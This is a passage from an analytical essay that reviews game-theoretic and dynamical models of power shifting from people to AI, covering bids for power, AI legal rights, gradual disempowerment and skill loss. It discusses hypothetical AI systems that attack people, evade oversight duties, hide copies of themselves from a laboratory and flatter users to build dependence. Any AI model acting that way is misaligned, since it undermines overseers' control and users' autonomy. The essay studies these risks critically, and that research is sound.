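In the calculations, both sides also know the odds. Suppose instead that people think they would win with probability 0.8 and the AI system thinks its own chance is 0.6, so at least one of them is wrong. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, people will demand at least 0.7 of everything and the AI system at least 0.5, which adds up to more than there is. They may then fight even if power isn't shifting. Overconfidence could also make the first bid come early. A system that needs a 0.6 chance of winning and wrongly believes it has 0.7 will try, and if it failed, that would warn everyone else.

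Promises between people and AI may not have to be worthless. If researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings, people might come to trust an AI system's promise more than a foreign government's. Researchers can't do this reliably yet, and it would only help people trust AI. An AI system would still have to trust a public that can elect a new government and change the law.

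Finally, the two-period calculation assumes that **the result of a fight lasts**. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that no version of the commitment theory at the time could explain both why wars start and how they end. Unless one side is wiped out, the mistrust that caused the war may remain afterward. People could delete one AI system and face the same problem a year later with another developer's model. If victory secured only the first period for them, fighting would be worth 0.7 plus whatever they could get in the second, and waiting would look better.

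### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein think a law against deleting or retraining AI systems would not by itself remove their motive to rebel. Every protection would leave the people who granted it worse off, so they would always be tempted to withdraw it. AI systems would foresee that, particularly if their growing strength gave people a reason to act soon. The remedy is also sensitive to the payoffs. If attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of it would work, because people would have to give the AI system at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and would then keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

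They propose that AI systems should instead be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to fight would be useless, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. In the earlier formula, C is now greater than W, so a bid for power would not be worthwhile even if success were certain.

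Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth a total of 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, an agent that valued next year's trade at less than about 80% of this year's would never reach 5,000. The possibility that trade might end also counts as a discount, so an AI system that expected people to replace it within a few years could still prefer to attack. More valuable exchanges would allow a larger discount, but the remedy depends on both sides expecting to trade for a long time.

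Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. None of this evidence involves a trading partner that can copy itself. The main combatants in the First World War had also traded heavily with one another, and Salib and Goldstein list that war among the conflicts arguably caused by fear of a rising power.

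People would also need something to sell. Even if AI systems became better than people at every task, they might still hire people for the less valuable ones. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which never has enough chips. It could look after its own servers, but that would take computing time away from finding primes, so it pays people to do the work. If the system were short of energy instead, it would gain more by taking people's power stations than by hiring them, because people need energy to live.

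The most serious objection is that rights would help AI systems gather the resources for a successful bid. Raising C from 60 to 90 raises the chance of success needed to make a bid worthwhile from 0.6 to 0.9. But if the system's new wealth also raises its actual chance from 0.5 to 0.95, a bid becomes worthwhile when it wasn't before. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can only delay or prevent it. Their reply holds only if their prisoner's dilemma is the right model. If people could have kept a moderately capable system under control for years without giving it property, doing so could create the danger that rights were meant to remove.

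Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight or invest in weapons and political influence, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely and no right to comprehensive privacy. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked, which would lower W, the value of winning. With C at 60, cutting W from 100 to 75 raises the required chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8.

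These duties deal with much of the danger if people can enforce them, but a system powerful enough to make them necessary may also be good at evading them. There is a case for testing small, reversible versions of the idea, such as enforceable payments to AI systems that disclose their own misalignment. General property rights would be hard to withdraw, because confiscating AI systems' wealth would give them the reason to fight that the rights were meant to remove.

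Agreements among people to develop AI more slowly would also address the problem, by keeping q from rising so quickly, but they have their own commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state succeeds. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage next year has little reason to trust the rival's promise not to use it. Inspections could help, because each government could then rely on its inspectors' findings rather than its rival's promise.

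### An opportunity or a tipping point

An AI system crosses a threshold when a bid for power becomes worthwhile, but crossing it doesn't by itself tip the balance of power. If a system has a 0.7 chance of success and cooperation is worth 60, it would gain by making a bid. If people then raise the value of cooperation to 90, it would no longer gain, even though its abilities haven't changed. In this example, the crossing doesn't sustain itself, and people reverse it without pushing conditions back further than where they began. Until the system acts, it has only an opportunity, though if it is nearly certain to win, it can already overrule people.

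A successful bid could be a tipping point if the winner used its new power to make itself harder to remove. A failed bid might shift power the other way if it led people to build controls that made the next attempt less likely to work.

Trust between the two sides could break down even if neither grew stronger. With contract rights, Salib and Goldstein's game has two stable outcomes, peace and mutual attack, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs stay the same. Each side should then cooperate only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will. A slightly worried laboratory might install a faster shutdown system. Its AI, now less sure of the laboratory's intentions, might hide a copy of itself, and the laboratory would have good reason to be alarmed if it found the copy.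 If each precaution provoked a larger one, each side's confidence that the other would cooperate could fall below one half. Attacking would then be the best choice for both, even though neither had wanted it.

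## Gradual shifts through competition and dependence

Power could also pass to AI systems through gradual disempowerment, without a bid for power, an attack or any mistrust. This might only be a steady decline that would stop when its outside cause stopped. Whether it includes a tipping point depends on how each loss of influence affects people's ability to prevent the next one.

### Why institutions have served people

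Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions have also needed people in order to function. This second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that could run without people.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of output for more than a century. Coffee shops open because people have money for coffee, and people have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Governments need people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Cultures depend on people too, so a custom that ruined the community practising it usually died out with that community.

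Institutions that need people can still treat them terribly, as slave plantations did. Kulveit and colleagues accept this. They claim only that relying on people limited how badly a society could treat them, because a system that stopped meeting basic human needs eventually collapsed. They point to rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxes and are less answerable to their citizens. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. Institutions that citizens built while the government depended on them for taxes can therefore outlast that dependence, at least for some decades.

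### From replacement to a lasting loss

The next premise is that AI can replace people in all three systems. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI systems may eventually do both kinds of task, leaving workers who lose one job with no better one to move into.

Competition would reward employers for replacing people with AI. An engineer takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. Employers pay social security contributions for people but not for software. A company that checks every decision its AI makes is also slower than a rival that doesn't. Governments also compete, and in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's power to depend partly on how many advanced AI chips it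 has.

People may react before AI can do a job. If students expect software to replace translators, fewer of them will study languages. Publishers will then find it harder to hire good translators and will turn to software sooner.

Competition is probably a weaker force on governments than on companies. A bakery that ignores a much cheaper oven may close within a few years, but a ministry that is slow to adopt AI doesn't go bankrupt. Governments would feel the pressure mainly through trade and the fear of war, so they may have more time to decide what to keep under human control.

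AI could also make institutions better at things that already harm people. A casino, for example, would want a system that works out what keeps each customer gambling.

Finally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another until they became effectively irreversible. Earlier governments needed human soldiers, who could refuse an order or let a revolt succeed, and an automated army would remove that check. The argument is persuasive for a late stage, when AI systems can maintain themselves. As long as power stations and chip factories need human technicians, people could still regain influence by refusing to work.

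### One loop between the economy and the state

In an imaginary country, a loss in the economy could weaken people's hold on the state and then come back to the economy as a further loss:

1. Insurance companies replace most of their claims staff with AI. Wages fall and profits rise.
2. The treasury collects less tax from clerks' wages and more from the profits of a few companies.
3. A minister wants insurers to have a person review every rejected claim. The companies warn that this would cut their profits, and therefore her revenue, and they pay for advertisements against it. The former clerks want the rule, but they pay little tax now and have no work to withdraw. She drops it.
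4. Banks and law firms had been waiting to see whether they would face a similar rule. They now replace their own staff, more of the tax revenue shifts to company profits, and the loop starts again.

Taxing the companies to pay every former clerk an income could backfire, because the clerks would then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden," because people protect themselves from the economy by relying more on a government that has less reason to listen to them.

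Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the strength of both links. Suppose that automating 1% of jobs moves 0.8% of tax revenue from wages to AI profits, and that each 1% of revenue moved loosens the rules enough for companies to automate another 1.5% of jobs. Each round of automation then leads to another 1.2 times as large (0.8 × 1.5), so the change keeps growing. If each 1% of revenue moved led companies to automate only another 1% of jobs, each round would be 0.8 times as large as the last, and the total increase in automation would level off at five times the initial increase.

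Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that such links exist, but they don't estimate how strong the links are, and they list "thresholds or tipping points" among the questions for future research. Their argument therefore fits a steady decline in people's influence as well as it fits a tipping point. Companies might replace staff only because AI gets cheaper every year. The difference would show if AI stopped improving and its price stopped falling. Companies would finish adopting the AI that was already profitable, and if people's influence kept shrinking after that, the change would be sustaining itself.

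A sudden drop in wages wouldn't prove there was a tipping point either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. The collapse would be a sudden disaster for workers, but it isn't a tipping point, because automation in the model follows a fixed timetable whatever happens to wages.

### A weakened society and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents an accumulative hypothesis, under which AI causes a series of smaller harms, such as misinformation, intrusive surveillance and job losses. Society partly recovers from some of them but becomes weaker overall, until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" story set in 2040.

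A shock spreads because systems depend on one another. When one automated trader makes a mistake, others react to the resulting price and move it further. If the banks are already fragile and the public no longer believes official statements, the market losses could set off a bank run.

This account comes closer to a tipping point than a steady decline does. It resembles the port example, in which an epidemic tipped control to AI. Kasirzadeh draws a critical threshold in her diagram but leaves estimating its value to other research. To show that there is a tipping point, she would also have to identify the feedback that prevents recovery, since societies have recovered from wars and financial crashes.

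If the electricity grid failed for months, the balance of power between people and AI might not shift, because AI systems would stop working too. Power would shift only if something else happened, such as an emergency government putting AI in charge of rationing and never being able to take the job back.

### When human judgement stops paying

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a scenario without harm or misalignment, in which AI acts in everyone's best interests. As the AI gets better at choosing people's jobs, partners and leaders, they let it make more of their choices, until they reach a tipping point where "it no longer makes sense to rely on human decision-making".

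Krook uses driverless cars as one example, citing insurance data in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. But a car designed to prevent harm might refuse to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Krook thinks that if AI made every decision on the same principle, humanity would live under a kind of conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone a court considers incapable.

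The point at which AI chooses better than people is only a threshold, like the founder's majority of votes, because people could go back to choosing for themselves if an update made the AI worse. Krook describes a loop that could make it a tipping point, in which people who stop making decisions lose the skill and then have more reason to rely on AI. He would need to show that this loop can sustain itself and that the skills are hard to regain. He calls the decline "irrevocable" but elsewhere says that relearning may take a long time, which implies that it is possible. Spears regained control of her life through a court outside the arrangement, but humanity would have no such court.

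Krook's argument is also in tension with his own view that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. Anyone who agrees with that view has a good reason to keep making decisions that AI would make better, so they might never reach the tipping point. There is some evidence that people keep certain decisions for themselves. In a survey Krook wrote with Tina Seabrooke and others, people were willing to rely on a language model for advice about tax, tenancy or traffic law, but not about divorce.

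### The missing resistance

The woman whose car kept her at home might well join a campaign against such cars. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual accounts leave out this kind of reaction, focusing on those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. He says they describe only reinforcing feedback, with people looking on while technology determines what happens to them. He thinks this makes their forecasts implausible, because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

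English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts if AI takes many people's jobs. People whose livelihoods depend on AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and those who had lost out might organise against them. Many of the losers would be highly skilled, which could make them better organisers than earlier machine-breakers.

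Resistance to AI doesn't have to reflect its real effects. Voters who blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management may demand restrictions on it. Jedlička also cites reactance theory from psychology, which predicts that people will try to regain a freedom they feel is being taken away.

He adds that countries would respond differently. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He therefore thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely, and expects AI's spread to take different paths and possibly to stall or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues would worry that the most cautious countries would end up the weakest. But a country that had kept its human officials could help its neighbours train new ones.

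The gradual accounts do discuss resistance, so it goes too far to say that they contain only reinforcing feedback. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account governments respond with more of it. Jedlička is right, however, that neither paper examines how strong resistance might be or when it could succeed.

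His own examples don't show that it would win. He admits that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. The screenwriters had a stronger position because film studios couldn't easily replace them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that advantage.

### Resistance that weakens with use of AI

Both sides could be right at different times. In the loop with a gain of 1.2, each 1% of jobs automated leads to another 1.2%. Suppose public resistance prevents 0.6 percentage points of that while people still have all their leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and proportionally less as they lose it.

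| Leverage people still have | Automation that resistance prevents | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Half | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A third | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| A fifth | 0.12 | 1.08 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern. At first, each push towards automation causes about two and a half times as much change as the push itself, then dies out. Once people have less than a third of their original leverage, the change sustains itself. Without resistance, the gain would be 1.2 from the start, so there would be no threshold. Adding the feedback that Jedlička says is missing therefore introduces a threshold into Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which previously had none.

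They would still have to show that the new state lasts, for instance because unions have dissolved and few people can do the old jobs. If resistance weakens this way, a successful strike today is poor evidence that a similar one would succeed in twenty years.

### A break caused by expectation

People may resist advanced AI before it arrives because they expect it to come. Jedlička defines a "social singularity" as a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, a point at which AI advances beyond some critical threshold. This break could come before the technological singularity and change what happens to the technology, whereas discussions of the technological singularity usually assume that society changes when the technology does.

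In 2008, banks' fear of a crisis made it worse, but expectations about AI might have the opposite effect. If enough people believed that a singularity was near and forced governments to halt AI development, they would prevent the singularity they expected.

Jedlička reserves the term for reactions strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or a delayed law wouldn't be enough. The alarm of 2026 doesn't clearly qualify, since the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were brief and mainly followed actual incidents.

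Expectations could also make matters worse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres. Jedlička accepts that expectations can speed AI up as well as slow it down, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

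The idea is a useful warning against treating public opinion as fixed, but it doesn't show which way power would move. A social singularity would be a tipping point only if the reaction sustained itself and its results lasted, so a ban on training advanced AI would not qualify if the next government repealed it.

### If people stop wanting to resist

Jedlička's objection assumes that people would mind losing influence. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), published shortly before Jedlička's paper, gives a reason they might not. People notice when they can't find work, but culture shapes what they want in the first place. If AI changed their values slowly enough, they would feel they had changed their own minds, and nobody would feel a loss worth resisting.

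Sahoo uses the term memetic capture for a process in which AI systems write more of the songs and stories, choose which ones people see and hear, and replace the friends and teachers with whom people work out their opinions. Someone who has discussed politics only with an AI companion might see nothing wrong with letting AI write the national budget. Voters who thought this way would elect governments that regulated AI lightly, so its use would spread and change the culture further.

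In the numerical example, resistance would then fall while people still had all their leverage. If only a quarter of them still cared enough to object, resistance would prevent 0.15 instead of 0.6, and the gain would be 1.05. The change could sustain itself even though workers could have stopped it at any time.

People could lose power to AI even if human culture thrived. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible future to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern technology to make and share more elaborate art than before but have little influence over the states they live in.

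The evidence for capture is thin so far. Sahoo asserts that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but cites only a book chapter from 2014. Sahoo also regards Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an example of capture on a tiny scale. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Yet people noticed Sydney at once, and Kulveit and colleagues report that AI companies now usually adjust their models to prevent them from adopting the personality, which is a form of stabilising feedback.

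AI companions may be a more serious case. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. He expects some people to become attached to AI and others to rebel against it, so a culture might split instead of drifting in one direction.

Capture is also hard to distinguish from an honest change of mind, because neither contented people nor people whose wishes AI has reshaped would object. Sahoo proposes an index that doesn't rely on how people feel. It combines the share of popular works made by people, the share of recommendations chosen by people, how much people interact with one another rather than with AI, and how varied AI's output is. The index would measure how far AI had entered a culture, but not whether it had changed anyone's wishes. Researchers could better test for that change by following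 similar towns where people use AI companions to different degrees, and checking whether heavier use makes residents less willing to object when officials hand over to AI a decision the residents once cared about.

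## A mathematical model of skill loss with a threshold

Krook described a loop of fading skill and growing reliance on AI but didn't show that it could sustain itself. In a March preprint, *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) wrote a similar loop as a pair of equations and looked for the point where it becomes self-sustaining. The title compares the way better AI destabilises human skill in their model to a result in ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both prey and predators.

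### Two equations

The model follows two quantities. Human capability, H, is the share of full competence that people have at some kind of work, from 0 to 1. Delegation, D, is the share of that work they hand to AI. The AI's own capability, K, stays constant and uses the same scale as H. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, with rate α. It contains 1 − D because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. They learn slowly when they are close to mastery (1 − H) or have little skill to build on (H + ε). The small number ε means that someone with no skill can still start learning, though very slowly. The second term is forgetting, with rate β. People forget faster when they delegate more and when they have more skill to lose.

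Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first term, people delegate more if the AI is better than they are and less if it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The second term, with strength δ, represents social pressure, where people also delegate when everyone around them does. Both terms approach zero as D approaches 0 or 1.

Delegation reduces practice, lack of practice lowers H, and a lower H makes the AI look better by comparison, so people delegate more.

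### Two stable states and a saddle

When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). The model also has a saddle between them, a balance point that the system leaves after almost any disturbance. The boundary between the two basins of attraction runs through the saddle and plays the same role as the ridge in the one-variable model of tipping.

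For illustration, let γ = 1, δ = 0.5, α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0. These values are invented for the example. Neither H nor D changes at the saddle, so

0.1(1 − H)(1 − D) = 0.05D and D = 2(H − K)

The table gives the solution for three levels of AI capability. It also shows what happens to an accounts department that starts with H at 0.9 and gives a fifth of its work to AI.

| AI capability, K | H at the saddle | D at the saddle | Where the department ends up |
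|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.32 | Full skill, no delegation |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.14 | No skill, full delegation |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | No skill, full delegation |

At first the department loses skill slowly in every case, because forgetting (0.009 per unit of time) slightly outpaces learning (0.0072). With K at 0.6, the accountants see that they do better work than the AI and take tasks back. Once they delegate less than about 17% of the work, their skill grows again. With K at 0.85, they are still better than the AI, but the pressure to copy their colleagues outweighs that advantage. Delegation rises and skill falls, and each change speeds up the other. Without that pressure, the same department would recover.

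As AI improves, the saddle moves towards the skilled state, so a smaller push can tip a skilled workforce into dependence. The saddle and the skilled state merge at K = 1, where the AI matches a fully competent person, and above K = 1 only the dependent state is stable.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, found a similar pattern with different equations. When they held delegation constant, skill always settled at a single level. Two outcomes were possible only when people adjusted their delegation based on the AI's performance. In their model, beginners are the most vulnerable, since even modest delegation can put them on the side of the boundary that leads to low skill. AI can also improve people's results at first but later leave them worse off than if they had never used it, so anyone watching only the results would see no reason to stop.

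The agreement suggests that the two outcomes don't depend on one formula. It is weaker evidence about real workplaces, because both models assume that practice builds skill, disuse erodes it and people delegate according to performance. Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a way to study the pattern and don't calibrate it to real behaviour.

### The threshold at 0.85

In the equations, the skilled state disappears when K reaches 1. Park and colleagues report a lower threshold, about 0.85, from a simulation of 100 people who each learn, forget and delegate with some random variation. Random variation can push people over the boundary while the skilled state still exists, as the epidemic did in the port example.

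The simulation ran 50 times at each of 50 levels of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. At the steepest point, raising K by 0.01 lowered H by about 0.12. With other parameter values, the threshold ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

The 0.85 threshold also depends on people's initial skill and delegation. The simulation starts with H near 0.8 and D near 0.1, and a population that started with less skill or more delegation would collapse at a lower K. The threshold also depends on what Park and colleagues call scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which they set at 0.7. They report that a broader scope lowers the threshold, but scope appears in neither equation, so readers can't work out its effect from the printed model.

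The paper compares real systems with the threshold by dividing each AI's test score by that of human experts and averaging the result over four tests, in general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. By this measure, GPT-3.5 had a K of 0.57 and GPT-4 had 0.86. GPT-4 would therefore have passed the threshold when it came out in March 2023, although a lower published estimate of its bar exam result would reduce its K to 0.83. The three later models in the paper's table have K values between 0.94 and 0.96.

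If both the threshold and the scores were right, human skill should have begun to collapse by 2024 at the latest. The model doesn't predict how fast it would collapse, because its unit of time is a session in one application and a month in another. The scores may also be too high, since passing a bar exam is a small part of being a lawyer, and Park and colleagues call them upper bounds. They concede that current evidence doesn't support a threshold, and call it "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". That description is fair, so 0.85 shouldn't be used as a limit in policy.

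### The deskilling studies

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate using one number from each of four studies of people who had used AI or another automated aid.

| Skill | Loss they assume | Period | Forgetting rate, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Detecting precancerous growths in colonoscopies | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way without GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
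| Airline pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The model can match any single loss exactly with the right value of β, so these fits can't test it, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the figures also measure something other than forgetting.

The school figure comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. Students who practised mathematics with a tool much like ordinary ChatGPT got 48% higher grades during practice than students who never had it, but scored 17% lower than them after losing access. Because the 17% is a gap between two groups, the students who used the tool may have forgotten nothing and only learned less, which belongs in the model's learning term.

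The calculation of β also assumes that the loss built up over four sessions. But according to The Hechinger Report, the sessions covered four different topics, and the students took a test soon after practising each one. Those tests can't show whether a loss builds up across sessions or whether it lasts. Park and colleagues still cite the experiment as preliminary support for their claim that people recover only if they have kept up some practice.

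A second group of students had a tool with instructions designed to protect learning. Their practice grades were 127% higher than those of students without AI, a larger gain than the first group's, and the later harm largely disappeared. Park and colleagues attribute this to a lower D, because the tool gave hints instead of answers. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that an AI system's design can matter as much as its capability.

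Evidence that students learn less when AI does the thinking has grown since then. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper that has similar findings but has not yet been peer reviewed.

The colonoscopy result is closer to what the model describes, because it concerns people who already had the skill. According to Park and colleagues, 19 experienced endoscopists worked with AI for 12 weeks, and their detection rate without it was 21% lower afterward. A single drop can't show whether the loss would continue, level off or reverse within a month of ordinary work.

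Their use of the pilot study is harder to defend. They report that 38% of pilots failed basic tasks in a simulator after long use of autopilots, and they treat this as a 38% fall in average skill because nearly all the pilots had once passed. This doesn't follow, because the same number would fail if every pilot had lost 5% of their skill and 38% of them had previously been only just good enough to pass. The navigation figure has a similar problem. It comes from a correlation between GPS use and declining spatial memory, which shows how closely the two go together but not how much memory people lost.

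### School test scores and the internet

Park and colleagues also tested the capability equation on mathematics results from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. They used 102 national scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters shared by all the countries, the equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

Park and colleagues had no data on how much schoolwork pupils delegated, so they used the share of each country's population with internet access. This share was 2% in Indonesia in 2003 and 97% in Sweden in 2022. Access is a poor measure of delegation, because a pupil can use the internet to copy an answer or to watch a lesson on fractions. Almost the whole period was also before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A link between internet access and falling scores might reflect phones in classrooms or changes in teaching, and Park and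 colleagues accept that their data can't establish a cause.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks. Countries had very different scores in 2003, and three shared parameters can't produce those differences, so the equation presumably starts from each country's actual score. If so, the starting scores already account for much of the variation. A simpler model, with a starting level for each country and one common rate of decline, accounts for 96.1% of the variation without including the internet. Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it has 3 parameters rather than 16, but that count leaves out the starting scores.

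More importantly, the exercise can't show a tipping point. It treats delegation as an outside input to the first equation and never uses the second, in which falling skill leads people to delegate more. Without that feedback, the model has no second stable state.

### How hard recovery would be

According to Park and colleagues, a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. They say this near-irreversibility emerges from the mathematics rather than being assumed, but it comes from the factor H + ε in the learning term, which is itself an assumption. Under that assumption, people without a skill can hardly begin to learn it. This is wrong for a beginner with a good teacher, but more plausible for a profession whose teachers have all retired.

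Even with this assumption, recovery is much faster than they claim. For their standard values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, they say in their supplement that going from no skill to half of full competence takes about 2,000 units of time once the AI is gone. Solving their equation gives about 92 units, because learning speeds up as skill returns. The main text gives 78 units for recovery with the same ε. With their forgetting rate of 0.03, full delegation would take about 150 units to reduce skill from 1 to 0.01, so regaining half the skill would take less time than losing nearly all of it.

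If learning didn't depend on existing skill, the first term would be α(1 − H)(1 − D). The model would still have two stable states and a tipping point, but the same recovery would take only 14 units. The claim that recovery could take centuries therefore depends on the disputed assumption that learning depends on existing skill.

While the AI remains available, no reduction in K can restore human control in this model, whereas enough pressure in the opposite direction restored it in the one-variable model of tipping. When H is 0, people keep delegating even if K also falls to 0, because everyone else is delegating. This unlimited hysteresis is hard to believe, since real people would eventually abandon a tool that never worked.

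### Practice without AI

Park and colleagues then simulated a rule that obliges people to do some of their work without AI, with K at 0.9.

| Share of work done without AI under the rule | Capability that remains, H |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

They emphasise that 20% practice, or one day a week, preserves 92% more capability than having no rule. But capability without a rule is very low, so people would still have less than a third of full competence. This contradicts the statement in their introduction that such a rule preserves most human capability. In the simulation, people would have to practise two days a week to keep even half.

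An unreliable AI can have a similar effect by accident. In the model, human capability settled at 0.35 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.13 when it never failed. A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by scheduling periods when they work without the AI.

One objection is that people who stop doing one task can get better at another. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills and a fixed amount of time. When all the time saved on one skill went to the other, total capability rose slightly, as long as AI was good at only the first. Once AI was good at both, both skills collapsed. The collapse assumes that people run out of worthwhile things to learn, and whether they do depends on how broad AI's abilities become.

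Practice preserves skill whether or not this model is right, but the model's percentages are much less certain. An employer who wanted to know how much practice is enough would learn more from giving similar teams different amounts of practice and testing them without AI every few months than from the model.

### When lost skill becomes lost power

H measures what people can do without AI, but their power depends on which outcomes they can bring about by any means, including by asking someone else. For example, most people in rich countries have lost the skill their ancestors needed to grow enough food to live on, but they still decide what to eat because farmers and shops compete to supply them.

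A loss of skill counts as a loss of power only when it comes with other losses. Suppose a company's accounts department has forgotten how to do accounts, and its AI starts to hide the company's debts. The managers keep their power over the accounts if they can notice the problem and then hire an outside accountant or switch to another supplier's system. But if no accountant still has the skill and every available system would also hide the debts, the managers have lost that power.

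The skill needed to check work can also differ from the skill needed to do it. Somebody who couldn't design a bridge can see that one has collapsed, but finding a subtle error in a tax calculation may require nearly as much knowledge as doing the calculation. People might therefore lose power in some domains well before H reaches zero, and keep it in others afterwards. The model would need a third quantity to represent this, such as the count, described earlier, of goals people could still reach if the AI worked against them.

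*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) measures power in almost this way. In its model, an AI can only give advice, and a person follows that advice in a share s of decisions. The person's power is what they can guarantee whatever the AI recommends. If the AI always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway, they get everything they want, but they can guarantee the right choice only in the remaining share, 1 − s, because the AI could change its advice tomorrow. They have lost power without forgetting anything or suffering any harm. The result depends on the assumption that reliance is a habit the person can't drop at will. That assumption fits a driver following a satnav better than a minister with several rival advisers.

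Oberman also asks when an AI adviser whose reward is the user's approval would benefit from making people dependent. A flattering message that encourages reliance is slightly less useful, so in the main example it immediately lowers approval by 0.1. If the person starts with no reliance, the message also raises s by 0.01. Users who rely on the AI more approve of it more, so this adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. When the AI opens with such a message, the later gains add up to about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the initial loss, but about 0.102 in a session of 16 rounds, which is more. An AI optimised purely for approval could therefore build dependence without aiming to gain power.

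The session-length threshold is reversible, since going back to 15 rounds and clearing the accumulated reliance between sessions removes the AI's incentive to persuade users not to use their own judgement. This wouldn't restore skills that users had already lost, which Oberman leaves out of the model. Compulsory practice can keep people competent but still leave that incentive in place.

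## Warning signs and what today's data measure

Mathematical models can place a threshold at an exact value, but a real employer or government can't look up how close it is to the threshold. Ecologists and climate scientists have the same problem with lakes and ice sheets, and many of them look for warnings in how a system recovers from small disturbances.

### Slower recovery

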